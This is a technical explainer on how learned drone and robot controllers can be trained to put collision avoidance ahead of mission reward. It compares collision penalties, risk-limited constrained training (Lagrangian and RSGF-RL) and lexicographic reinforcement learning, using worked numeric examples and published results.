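# Putting Collision Avoidance Before the Mission in Learned Drone and Robot Controllers

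## What it means for a learned controller to put safety first

Safe reinforcement learning trains controllers to complete a task while respecting safety constraints. For drones and mobile robots, the main constraint is usually to avoid collisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to score as many points as possible, and designers can subtract points for collisions. This penalty discourages collisions but does not put avoiding them ahead of the mission. Much of the research on giving collision avoidance priority splits the controller into a mission part and a safety part, and fixes in advance which one prevails when they conflict.

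### Reinforcement learning on one delivery drone

The state of a drone carrying parcels across a town is its position, velocity, tilt and battery charge at a given moment, along with the positions of nearby obstacles. The drone's sensors capture only some of this information, which is called the observation. An action is a command the controller can give next, such as a new velocity. The policy is the rule that turns the state or observation into an action, and today it is usually a neural network.

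During training, software attaches a number to each step, the reward. The delivery drone might earn 100 points for reaching the customer and lose a tenth of a point for every tenth of a second in the air. One flight, from take-off to landing or crash, is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Training runs a great many episodes, mostly in simulation, and adjusts the network so as to raise the expected return:

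J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over everything the policy does not control, such as gusts, sensor noise and other traffic. Taking this average causes the problem with collision penalties.

### From the policy to the motors

A policy rarely drives the motors directly. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained one for the Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter. It issues velocity commands 100 times a second in simulation, and the drone's onboard low-level controller tracks them. Other policies command an acceleration or the drone's attitude (the tilt of its body). A safety filter can be added between the policy and the motors to check each command. But a safe command keeps the drone safe only if the low-level controller follows it closely enough.

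Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds a higher-level policy that sets goals or picks skills, such as "follow this lane" or "hover here", for lower-level policies to carry out. *Decentralized Consensus Inference-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Constrained UAV Pursuit-Evasion Game* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this to eight simulated drones that must cover target areas in formation while an adversary chases them. In its system, CI-HRL, the higher-level policy picks one of nine anchor points every ten time steps. A lower-level policy turns the anchor point into accelerations, and PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, turns the accelerations into thrust. The higher-level policy therefore has to learn a sequence of 40 decisions in a 400-step training episode, instead of 400.

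A hierarchical controller does not automatically put safety first. In CI-HRL, the lower-level policy learns obstacle avoidance, navigation and formation together from one weighted sum of rewards.

### Why a collision penalty sets an exchange rate

Suppose the delivery drone can take a shortcut between two buildings. The time saved is worth 10 points, but the shortcut adds a 1% risk of collision. If the penalty for a collision is 500 points, the expected penalty from the shortcut is 0.01 × 500 = 5 points. That is less than the 10 points gained, so a policy that maximises expected return takes the shortcut.

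The designer raises the collision penalty to 2,000. The shortcut's expected penalty is now 20, so the policy flies the long way round. Another shortcut, also worth 10 points, has a collision risk of 0.1%. Its expected penalty is only 2, so the policy takes it to maximize expected reward. Over a thousand such deliveries, the drone would crash once on average.

A policy gains from a shortcut worth b points whenever the added collision risk is below b divided by the collision penalty. For a 10-point shortcut, the break-even risk is 2% at a penalty of 500 and 0.5% at 2,000. A bigger penalty lowers the break-even risk, but no finite penalty brings it to zero, and a more valuable delivery raises it again.

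Published exchange rates can be startling. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions from research on self-driving cars. For nine of them they could compare the return of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives well and crashes halfway. Seven of the nine ranked the crash higher. They then calculated how many kilometres per collision each reward function would demand before driving beat staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would approve a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine belonged to a racing video game, where road standards hardly apply.)

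One reason designers keep penalties low is that a beginner policy crashes constantly, and under a heavy penalty it may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy or raising the penalty's weight gradually during training. Both make learning easier, but the designer still has to choose a final weight.

Xiang and colleagues had the same difficulty with their drones. Standard training produced good formations but frequent collisions when they gave collision avoidance a small weight, and poor formations when they increased the weight. In their tests with eight drones, a policy trained without obstacles held formation for an average of 45.8 seconds per episode, with a collision probability of 13.2%. A policy trained from scratch among obstacles had a collision probability of 2.6% but held formation for an average of 0.1 seconds.

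To fix this, they trained the formation and avoidance parts of the network in separate environments, joined them, and trained the result further. This worked well, giving 41.5 seconds in formation at a collision probability of 1.1%. It improved the trade-off between safety and formation but did not remove it, because the joined policy still maximises a weighted sum. A more cautious variant, which reacts to obstacles as if they were closer, cut the collision probability to 0.6% but also cut the time in formation to 20.3 seconds.

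Finding the right penalty weight is laborious. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that a penalty coefficient encodes a trade-off rather than the level of safety the designer wants. The designer therefore has to guess a value, train, measure and guess again, and each guess requires a full training run. Mestres and colleagues found that a well-chosen penalty could match their own constrained method on a humanoid's squatting task, but the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to pick it beforehand. On the drone, raising the penalties made ordinary training unstable.

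Using a more complex formula to combine the reward terms does not solve the problem either. Huang, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *A Learning Framework For Cooperative Collision Avoidance of UAV Swarms*, multiply a formation term by a switch that is 1 in safe flight and 0 on collision, and describe this as prioritising safety. The formation term is the cosine of the angle between the drone's actual and planned velocity, so a collision loses at most one point per step. When the drone is flying more than 90 degrees off its planned course, the term is negative and a collision would raise it to zero. A separate part of the reward steers the drones around obstacles, but the two parts are still simply added together.

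### When a large enough penalty does work

The argument so far holds only when chance affects the outcome of an action. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studied deterministic systems, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. It assumes that the system starts where failure is avoidable, and that once failure becomes unavoidable, it happens within some fixed number of steps, T. Under those conditions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure and is also the best of all the safe policies. This is because each action either leaves a way to avoid a crash or makes one certain, so no action carries a 0.1% crash risk with an expected penalty of only 2 points.

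The required penalty can still be very large because it grows with 1/γᵀ. If a crash takes up to 100 steps to happen, that factor is about 2.7 for γ = 0.99 and about 38,000 for γ = 0.9. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that very large penalties also hamper exploration and make the problem harder to solve numerically. Their theorem applies to optimal policies, which training only approximates.

The result does not carry over to tasks that tolerate some risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions, one that is safe and one that earns a reward and then fails. The best policy within the permitted risk picks the failing action a tenth of the time. If a penalty for failure replaces the risk limit, the best policy always fails when the penalty is below 10 and never fails when it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, including always failing.

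*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proves that a single scalar reward cannot express strict priority when outcomes are uncertain. The proof starts from an axiom called "Safety First", which holds that any gamble with some chance of the catastrophic outcome, however small, is worse than every gamble without it. This conflicts with the continuity assumption of classical utility theory. Under continuity, if a fast delivery is better than a slow one, and a slow one is better than a crash, then some gamble between the fast delivery and the crash is exactly as good as the slow delivery. A scalar reward always implies such a tie, but the axiom rules it out, because the gamble is better than the slow delivery when the crash probability is zero and worse at any probability above zero. The paper allows that a simpler scalar reward may suffice in a known, fixed environment,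 which is consistent with the deterministic case.

### Four meanings of "safety first"

If a penalty is not enough, the designer has to specify the priority of safety another way, and researchers define that priority in at least four different ways. All of them need a measure of danger separate from the reward. This is often a cost c, for instance 1 for each time step the drone spends within a metre of an obstacle and 0 otherwise.

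| Meaning | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d | Dangerous flights, if enough safe ones offset them |
| Limit on the probability of any violation | P(safe at every step of the flight) ≥ 1 − δ | A share δ of flights with violations of any length |
| Lexicographic order | Maximise the probability of safety; use return only to break ties | Only the risk that no available policy can remove |
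| Constraint at every step | cₜ ≤ w for every t | Nothing above w, provided a permitted action exists |

The limit on average cost defines a constrained Markov decision process, the most common formulation in the field, and Lagrangian training is a standard way to solve it. The formulation's weakness is that it limits only the average, regardless of how unsafe steps are distributed across flights. With a limit of 0.1 unsafe steps per flight and no discounting, 100 flights satisfy the limit whether one flight spends ten steps too close to a wall and the other 99 have no unsafe steps, or ten flights have one unsafe step each.

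A limit on the probability of any violation distinguishes these cases. With δ at 5%, the single bad flight is within the limit and the ten exceed it. The constraint does not depend on how long the bad flight lasted. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes an almost-sure version, in which the summed cost must stay under its limit with probability 1.

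A limit on the average number of unsafe steps can replace a limit on the probability of a violation. The chance of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a policy that averages at most δ unsafe steps per flight has violations in at most a fraction δ of flights. Mestres and colleagues trained their drone this way because constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly due to its sparse signal. The limit on the average is stricter than necessary. It would reject a policy that was unsafe in only one flight in a thousand if that flight had enough unsafe steps.

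Lexicographic order takes its name from the dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. For the drone, return matters only between policies with the same probability of safety. Under a 1% limit on risk, a policy with 0.2% risk can be passed over for one that delivers faster, as long as the faster policy's risk stays within 1%. A lexicographic order ranks a policy with 0.1% risk above one with 0.2%, whatever the difference in return. Taken literally, it keeps the delivery drone on the ground if flying carries any risk that staying put does not. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such objectives suit only cases where the goals cannot be traded off, and that these cases may be uncommon in practice.

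A per-step constraint applies to each step of the flight instead of to a sum over the whole flight. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such constraints "instantaneous", and they may apply to states, actions or costs. They also vary in strictness. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that some methods bound only the expected cost at each step, which leaves the distribution of violations uncontrolled, and it aims for a bound that holds with high probability.

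Under the strict reading, no amount of task reward can make up for a loss of safety, and only the lexicographic order fully meets that standard. The other formulations set a limit on risk that no reward justifies exceeding, but below that limit the controller can accept more risk to do the task better. This may well be the more sensible requirement for most deployed drones, though safety then depends on where the limit is set and whether the controller can actually stay within it.

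### The drone that cannot brake

A constraint checked at every step can still hold when a collision is already unavoidable, because anything with momentum needs distance to stop. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second toward a wall in a narrow corridor and can slow down by at most 5 metres per second in each second. It needs v²/2a = 10 metres to stop, where v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. At 6 metres from the wall, the drone still satisfies the constraint "do not touch the wall", but it will hit the wall at more than 6 metres per second whatever the controller commands. If it were flying at 3 metres per second at the same spot, it could stop in 0.9 metres.

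Safety depends on both position and speed. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) distinguishes collision-free states, in which the robot is not currently touching an obstacle, from safe states, in which some sequence of commands keeps it collision-free forever. States that are collision-free but not safe are called inevitable collision states. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) makes the same distinction between "instantaneously safe" states and a set of states that the controller can stay inside forever.

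That second notion is the control-invariant safe set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a set of safe states as control-invariant if some policy can keep the system inside the set forever from any starting point in it. In the corridor, the set consists of every combination of distance D and speed v for which D ≥ v²/2a. Under full braking, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a drone that starts in the set can stay there. A reaction delay of 0.2 seconds would add 2 metres to the stopping distance at full speed, making the set smaller.

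One line of algebra is enough for a corridor, but the computation is hard for a real drone. According to Derajić, standard solvers that divide the state space into a grid can handle about five or six state variables, take seconds to minutes even on small problems, and have to start again when the obstacles change. Neural networks can approximate the answer for larger models, up to 13 variables in the dissertation, but a small error near the boundary can label a state as safe when a collision is already unavoidable.

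A controller can use any control-invariant subset of the largest possible set, though a smaller set keeps the drone out of some places where it would have been safe. The controller needs a model of the braking, the delays and the movement of obstacles, because the set is only as trustworthy as that model. In the corridor, a rule that gives safety priority has to act 10 metres from the wall, while the air ahead is still empty.

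### Counting safety

Papers in this field report some mix of task success, collision rate, return and violations. Task success is usually the share of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal, and collision rate is the share in which it hits something. The two should be read together, because a drone that stays parked avoids collisions but never reaches its goal. Return is harder to interpret when it includes a collision penalty, because a higher figure may come from fewer crashes or from faster flights. Returns from different reward functions are also not comparable.

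A violation is any breach of the safety constraint. It may be much milder than a collision, such as entering a one-metre margin. Some authors count the time steps with a violation, while others count the episodes. Mestres and colleagues report the fraction of episodes with at least one violation. The two methods can give very different rates. If 5 flights out of 100 contain 20 violating steps each, and every flight lasts 1,000 steps, the violation rate is 5% by episode and 0.1% by time step.

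It also matters whether collisions are counted during training or only afterward. A policy can crash thousands of times in training before it becomes safe, which is tolerable in a simulator but ruinous on hardware. Tests are also often small. Xiang and colleagues averaged their formation results over 50 episodes. Even 50 independent flights without a collision are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true collision rate of nearly 6% per flight.

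## Training a drone under a limit on risk

A constrained Markov decision process sets a limit on average safety cost, and training has to find a policy that stays within it. Two 2026 systems do this for drones. One uses the standard Lagrangian method, in which a penalty weight rises and falls during training. The other, RSGF-RL, tests each change to the policy against the limit before making it, and has no penalty weight.

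### A drone in a simulated forest

In *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to reach a goal in a simulated 40-by-40-metre forest of 100, 200 or 300 cylinders. The drone's laser scanner has a range of 4 metres and returns only 144 distances, in 36 directions at four elevations. The policy takes these readings, the direction of the goal and the drone's own motion, and outputs a velocity for a conventional controller to track.

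Zhang and colleagues describe this as hierarchical control, but only the upper level learns, and neither level is a safety policy. Safety comes from a cost that the software records at each training step:

C = I + w × max(d_safe − d_min, 0) / d_safe

The indicator I is 1 if the drone collides or badly oversteps a boundary, and 0 otherwise. The margin term applies when d_min, the distance to the nearest detected obstacle, falls below d_safe. If d_safe is 1 metre and the weight w is 0.5, flying 0.6 metres from a trunk adds 0.2 to the cost at each step. The cost per step, averaged over each flight and then over all flights, must not exceed the limit d_limit.

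The reward still includes a collision penalty. The drone earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 50 for crashing, and earns extra points for keeping its distance from obstacles. On the first two terms alone, setting off would score better on average than hovering whenever the crash risk was below two-thirds. The penalty is therefore far too weak to put safety first, so training has to rely mostly on the constraint for that.

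### How the multiplier moves

The Lagrangian method folds the constraint into the objective with a multiplier, λ:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d_limit)

J_R is the expected return and J_C is the expected average cost. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current policy flies a batch of simulated flights, and the software records the reward and cost at every step.
2. Two networks, called critics, estimate the future reward and future cost from each state. Comparing these estimates with what followed an action gives the action's reward advantage and cost advantage, which are how much more reward and cost it brought than usual.
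3. The software subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update, then makes actions with a positive total more likely and those with a negative total less likely.
4. The multiplier changes in proportion to the gap between the measured cost C̄ and the limit, and never falls below zero: λ ← max(0, λ + η (C̄ − d_limit)).

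The numbers here are illustrative, since the paper gives no values for the limit, the margin weight or the step size η. Suppose the limit is 0.02, η is 10 and λ starts at 1. A shortcut between two trees has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 2, both held constant for simplicity.

| Round | λ | Shortcut's total, 3 − 2λ | Measured cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0.07 | 1.0 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5 |
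| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.5 + 10 × 0.02 = 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 0.01 | 1.7 − 10 × 0.01 = 1.6 |

The policy learns to take the shortcut in round 1 and to avoid it in round 3. By then the drone is flying more safely than the limit requires, so the multiplier starts to fall.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. The algorithm sets the trade-off between reward and danger, but at any given moment in training, a large enough reward advantage still outweighs the penalty for violating the constraint.

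The multiplier reacts only after risk has risen or fallen, so it can overshoot and oscillate. A PID controller, a standard feedback rule, can reduce this by responding to how far risk exceeds the limit, the accumulated excess and its trend. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the PID rule with the plain multiplier update on a simulated car swerving around an obstacle on a slippery road. Neither version collided in tests over ten random seeds, but the car reached its goal in 100% of runs with the PID rule and 90% with the plain update.

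The PID rule also needs careful tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that lowering one of the rule's settings from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate from 51% to 99.8% in a simulated car-pushing task.

### Success by obstacle density and speed

Zhang and colleagues count a test flight as a success if the drone reaches the goal without a collision. They added their components one at a time and also tested SAC and TD3, two other standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

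| Training method | 100 obstacles | 200 obstacles | 300 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 83.6% | 69.5% | 60.9% |
| PPO with a new network for laser data | 86.7% | 70.3% | 66.4% |
| The same, plus the cost limit | 96.9% | 90.6% | 86.7% |
| The same, plus training in gradually denser forests | 96.9% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| SAC | 86.7% | 73.4% | 66.4% |
| TD3 | 93.0% | 89.1% | 79.7% |

Adding the cost limit raised success by about 10 points in the sparsest forest and 20 in the other two. The methods share a training configuration, which suggests that plain PPO had the same collision penalty in its reward. If so, this is good evidence that adding a limit can raise success above what that penalty achieved alone, although a better-chosen penalty might have closed some of the gap.

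Every success rate in the paper is a multiple of 1/128, so each setting was probably tested with 128 flights. If so, the full system failed 7 of its 128 flights with 300 obstacles, and its true success rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 97%. With 200 obstacles, the system without gradual training succeeded on two more flights than TD3.

Zhang and colleagues define a collision rate but don't report it. The success rates imply that at most 3.1%, 4.7% and 5.5% of the full system's flights ended in a collision at the three densities. The true rates may be lower, because a flight also fails if the drone runs out of time or leaves its permitted altitude.

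They also varied the drone's maximum speed from 2 to 11 metres per second. The success rate was about 94% or higher in most settings and peaked near 99% at 6 metres per second among 100 obstacles. Among 300 obstacles, it dropped noticeably above 8 metres per second.

The scanner's range may explain part of the drop. To stop within 4 metres, a drone must brake at 8 metres per second squared if it is flying at 8 metres per second, and at about 15 if it is flying at 11. The drone can also swerve, but that gets harder as the forest gets denser. The safety cost depends only on distance, so at a given distance it is the same for a fast approach as for a slow one.

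### What an average limit lets through

An average limit can permit many crashes. In the illustrative example, a 200-step flight might end with nine steps inside the margin, at an average cost of 0.25, and then a crash with a cost of 1.5. The flight's average cost is about 0.019 per step, which is below the limit of 0.02, so every flight could end this way without breaking the constraint. Without the value of the real limit, we can't tell how many crashes it would allow.

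Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, tested a constraint that concentrates on the worst moments of a flight. They replace the average with a smooth approximation of the maximum:

C = (1/κ) log( (1/T) Σ exp(κ cₜ) )

With their setting of κ = 20, a 300-step flight with a cost of 1 at one step and 0 at the rest scores 0.71, while its ordinary average cost is 0.003. A flight with a steady cost of 0.1 scores 0.1 on both measures, so by the ordinary average it is about 30 times worse than the flight with one dangerous step.

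The test compared this constraint with fixed penalties and with CGPO, an existing method that limits the total cost of a flight. It covered 10,240 simulated flights with obstacles in the way. In this simulator, the drone can pass through an obstacle and still reach its goal.

| Training rule | Flights with a collision | Flights that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty weight of 4 | 99.2% | 100% |
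| Fixed penalty weight of 16 | 8.7% | 67.9% |
| Fixed penalty weight of 32 | 0.3% | 19.4% |
| Total cost limited to 5 | 4.1% | 10.3% |
| Total cost limited to 40 | 92.8% | 97.7% |
| Near-worst step limited | 0.4% | 100% |

The total-cost limit of 5 was too strict, and the limit of 40 was too loose. Under Tan and colleagues' cost function, a drone uses up a limit of 5 by flying half a metre from an obstacle for about a second, while a limit of 40 allows more than a second at an obstacle's surface. CGPO also updates its policy differently, so the table does not isolate the effect of the constraint. A separate check isolated it by comparing pairs of flights, one with a collision and one without. Ranking by the near-maximum placed the colliding flight as worse 99.8% of the time, against 69.7% for total cost.

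The near-worst-step limit is still not a guarantee for every step. The limit was 0.35 in training, but the measured value averaged 0.57 in the test flights. Tan and colleagues also count a collision only when the drone's centre enters an obstacle. In one flight in twenty, the centre passed within 1.8 centimetres of an obstacle or went inside it, which would be a collision for a drone of almost any size. They suggest enlarging the obstacles that the policy perceives.

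Fixed penalties can also work well. B2N, an earlier method with a different penalty, had no collisions and reached every goal in the same test, though it tracked the desired velocity less closely and less smoothly. With eight obstacles instead of four, its success rate fell to 58.3%, compared with 99.0% for the constrained policy.

### RSGF-RL: testing the update

Mestres and colleagues removed the multiplier. In their method, RSGF-RL (for "robust safe gradient flow"), PPO computes a change to the policy's parameters. RSGF-RL applies that change if it is acceptable, and otherwise applies the closest acceptable change.

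Let V be the policy's expected safety cost minus the permitted amount, so that the policy meets the constraint when V is zero or less. A proposed change ξ passes if

αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2) ‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

The middle term predicts how much the change will raise or lower V. The last term makes the test stricter for big changes, where that prediction is less reliable. The constant α controls how much of the remaining room under the limit one update may use.

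Suppose a policy has one parameter, boldness, and each added unit raises V by 1. As for the drone, α = 0.1 and β = 1. If V is −0.5, boldness can rise by at most 0.049 and still pass the test, so the algorithm reduces a proposed increase of 0.2 to 0.049. If V is +0.5, boldness must fall by at least 0.051, even if PPO proposes raising it. In both cases, the algorithm then multiplies the change by a step size. If no change passes the test, the algorithm ignores reward and changes the policy in the direction that reduces the estimated cost.

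This gives safety higher priority than Lagrangian training does, because reward only affects which of the acceptable changes the algorithm makes. The method still has settings to choose, including α, which was 5,000 times larger for the drone than for the humanoid. Mestres and colleagues report that the drone's settings needed little tuning.

### What the guarantee covers

RSGF-RL's guarantee involves two probabilities. The first is in the constraint itself, which requires the drone to stay in its safe set throughout a flight with a probability of at least 95%, or 90% for the humanoid. The second applies to training. If the first policy meets the constraint, then with high probability every later policy also meets it, up to an error term. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks toward that error term as training continues.

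The error term comes from random sampling error, which shrinks as the algorithm collects more flights before each update, and from bias in the estimates of V and its gradient. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) introduced the original method, and its proofs required unbiased estimates. PPO's estimates are biased, so the newer proof allows for bias. A designer who knew the size of the error term could tighten the limit by that amount.

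The proof also assumes that the constraint changes smoothly with the policy's parameters, that updates are small, and that some acceptable change always exists. Its main requirement is the number of flights, which grows with the number of parameters, and the drone's network has more than 130,000. If each part of the gradient estimate stays between −1 and 1 and the tolerated error is 0.1, the formula requires over 600 million flights per update for 95% confidence over the whole of training. In practice, each update used 8,192 simulated drones flying for about a quarter of a second.

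Training creates a further gap by discounting later costs by a factor of 0.99 per step. In a 10-second flight of 1,000 steps, a violation at the end counts about 0.00004 times as much as one at the start. The paper's formula for converting the discounted limit into a probability then gives an upper bound far above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The software averages costs over short segments of flight, so late violations count in practice, but the averaging adds to the bias.

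Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the conditions on the number of flights and step size, and that they have no tight bound on the bias. They also say that the policies were safer in practice than the theory guarantees. The evidence for RSGF-RL's safety therefore comes from its test results.

### RSGF-RL against ordinary PPO

The simulated drone flew to a target that changed every five seconds, among obstacles that moved either at random or toward the drone. A violation meant coming within 10 centimetres of an obstacle or the arena's edge. Ordinary PPO was trained with penalties for entering this margin, for being about to enter it, and for collisions. RSGF-RL's return was comparable to PPO's, though somewhat lower, and it entered the margin less often. Its share of episodes with a violation was low throughout training.

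The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned to walk, squat and crawl in simulation under limits on its posture, such as keeping its base at least 40 centimetres off the ground while squatting. RSGF-RL broke these limits much less often than ordinary PPO in all three tasks. However, PPO's reward in that comparison did not include the limits, so little in its training discouraged breaking them.

The squatting task is a fairer test. RSGF-RL was safer than PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier and earned a very similar return. It was also safer than constrained policy optimization (CPO), an older method that also restricts each update, and earned a higher return. Only PPO with a well-chosen penalty matched it. The paper gives these comparisons as training curves averaged over five runs, without exact rates.

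In hardware tests, the Crazyflie avoided obstacles, including two approaching at once, and stayed inside its arena. The humanoid policies also transferred to the real robot without further training. Mestres and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran or how many failed, so it is unclear from these demonstrations whether the drone meets its 95% target.

### Does a limit put safety first?

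Neither system gives safety strict priority, because both let the policy accept more risk for more reward within the limit. The multiplier and the update test also operate only during training. In flight, the network's commands go to the low-level controller without a safety check.

Another objection is that the policy learns to avoid violations by committing them during training. Zhang and colleagues' multiplier rises only when the measured cost is already over the limit. Cao, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) that learning from violations may be unacceptable in safety-critical applications. Running a safety filter during training can prevent many violations, though it also changes what the policy learns.

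Tan and colleagues reply that violations in a simulator have no physical consequences. This is a good answer to the worry about damage during training, but the policy also has to be safe outside the simulator. When they moved it to a more realistic simulator, the average deepest intrusion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97 millimetres. A real drone running the policy flew 11 of 12 legs of a cluttered course without a collision, but on the other leg it cut 8 centimetres into an obstacle.

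The best argument for training under a risk limit is that stronger guarantees require information the designer may not have. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* guarantees safety at every step, and its policies had no violations in simulated lane-keeping and quadrotor loops. This guarantee requires the designer to know exactly how the robot moves, describe the safe region mathematically, and supply a controller that provably keeps the robot inside a small part of that region. For a drone entering an unmapped forest with 144 laser readings, the designer has no such description of the surroundings.

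In flight, Zhang and colleagues' policy needs only a scanner and a controller that tracks velocities well. Training it requires a simulator that can detect collisions. They have not tested the trained policy on a real drone.

RSGF-RL also works without a certified safety controller, and its theory treats the robot's dynamics as unknown. But training the drone took about 790 million simulated steps, equivalent to three months of continuous flight. The safety cost also relied on exact obstacle positions and velocities from the simulator to predict clearance half a second ahead.

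Tan and colleagues' method requires the most of the three. The policy needs the position and radius of every obstacle, in flight as well as in training, and training needs a simulator whose equations the software can differentiate.

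## Ranking safety above reward: lexicographic reinforcement learning

Training under a risk limit requires the designer to choose the limit in advance. Strict lexicographic reinforcement learning needs no limit, because it trains the policy to be as safe as possible and uses task reward only to choose among equally safe policies. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) present the main algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They suggest this approach for designers who want the safest possible policy but don't know how much safety the environment allows.

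### Filtering actions by safety, then by reward

The simplest version learns two numbers for every action in every state. The safety value, Q₁, estimates how safe the rest of the flight will be if the drone takes that action now. The task value, Q₂, estimates how much reward the drone will still earn. The controller then picks an action in two steps:

1. It finds the highest safety value and discards every action that falls short of it by more than a tolerance, τ.
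2. Among the remaining actions, it takes the one with the highest task value.

The set of actions that survive the first step is

A(s) = { a : Q₁(s, a) ≥ max Q₁(s, a′) − τ }

Suppose the delivery drone reaches a row of houses and has four options, with these illustrative values:

| Action | Safety value (chance of no collision) | Task value (expected points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fly through the gap between two houses | 95.0% | 90 |
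| Go around the end of the row | 99.5% | 70 |
| Climb over the roofs | 99.8% | 60 |
| Land | 99.9% | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, every action with a safety value of at least 99.4% remains available, and the drone goes around the row. With a tolerance of 0.2 points, it climbs over the roofs. With a tolerance of 0.05 points, only landing is left. Raising the gap's task value from 90 to 9,000 would change none of these choices, whereas a large enough reward outweighs any fixed collision penalty.

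Learning the task values requires one change to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. Skalse and colleagues choose that best action only from those that pass the safety filter in the next state. Otherwise, the task value of approaching the houses would include 90 points for a gap that the drone will never fly through.

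Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under several conditions. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. (Taken literally, this rules out exact ties, the only case in which a strict ranking lets reward decide, so it presumably applies only to actions whose values differ.) In the example, the smallest difference in safety is 0.1 points, so the proof covers only tolerances at which the drone lands. They acknowledge that the tolerance condition is quite strong and that designers generally can't work out the permitted range beforehand.

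For larger tolerances, they prove that the learned policy eventually falls short of the best safety return by at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 times the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.5 points could reduce the safety return by up to 50 points over a whole flight, because the policy can lose half a point at every decision. This is a worst case, but a bound of 1 point would require a tolerance of 0.01.

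### Training the policy directly

A drone that commands continuous velocities has infinitely many actions, so the controller can't check them one by one. For such cases, Skalse and colleagues train the policy's parameters, θ, directly:

maximise K₂(θ) subject to K₁(θ) ≥ k₁ − τ

K₁ and K₂ measure performance on safety and on the task, and k₁ is the level of safety that training has reached. As in constrained training, a Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint, which here allows K₁ to fall below k₁ only by a tolerance that shrinks toward zero. The required level therefore comes from training rather than from the designer. Both objectives train at the same time, but the step size for the task shrinks faster than the one for safety, so safety has in effect settled by the time the task matters.

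This version has the same convergence guarantee as the algorithm it extends, such as PPO, and can likewise stop at a local optimum. Each update follows a weighted sum of the two objectives, with weights that change during training. The strict ranking therefore applies to the policy at the end of training, and Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms do not guarantee safety during training.

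They compared both versions with three constrained methods. In one test, a cart balanced a pole and incurred a cost for leaving a safe region. The action-value version earned the most reward of the safer methods, while the policy-gradient versions reduced cost more aggressively but earned less reward.

In another test, a car had to cross a busy intersection. None of the methods learned to avoid collisions, and all collided about as often as a random policy. The ranked policies still learned to earn more reward, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. This would be worrying on a real drone, because a controller that had failed to learn safety would carry on with the mission.

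### The drone that never takes off

The main objection to a strict ranking is that every real flight carries some risk. In the example, a strict ranking places landing, at 99.9%, above flying, at 99.8%, and it would do so even if the difference were one in a billion.

This happened in Skalse and colleagues' third test, in which an agent crosses a grid with a goal and some unsafe squares and has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction at each step. The action-value version was the safest method but earned no reward. The policy-gradient versions were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most reward. Since a safer policy existed, they apparently earned that reward by not fully following the strict ranking.

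Shakerinava and colleagues show that this behaviour follows from the preference itself. They build on a 1954 theorem by Hausner, which says that preferences satisfying the usual axioms of rational choice except continuity are equivalent to comparing lists of numbers in lexicographic order. Adding the "Safety First" axiom shortens the list to two numbers, the probability of safety and then the expected utility of the safe outcomes. A flight that ends in a crash scores (−1, 0), no matter how many parcels the drone delivered before crashing.

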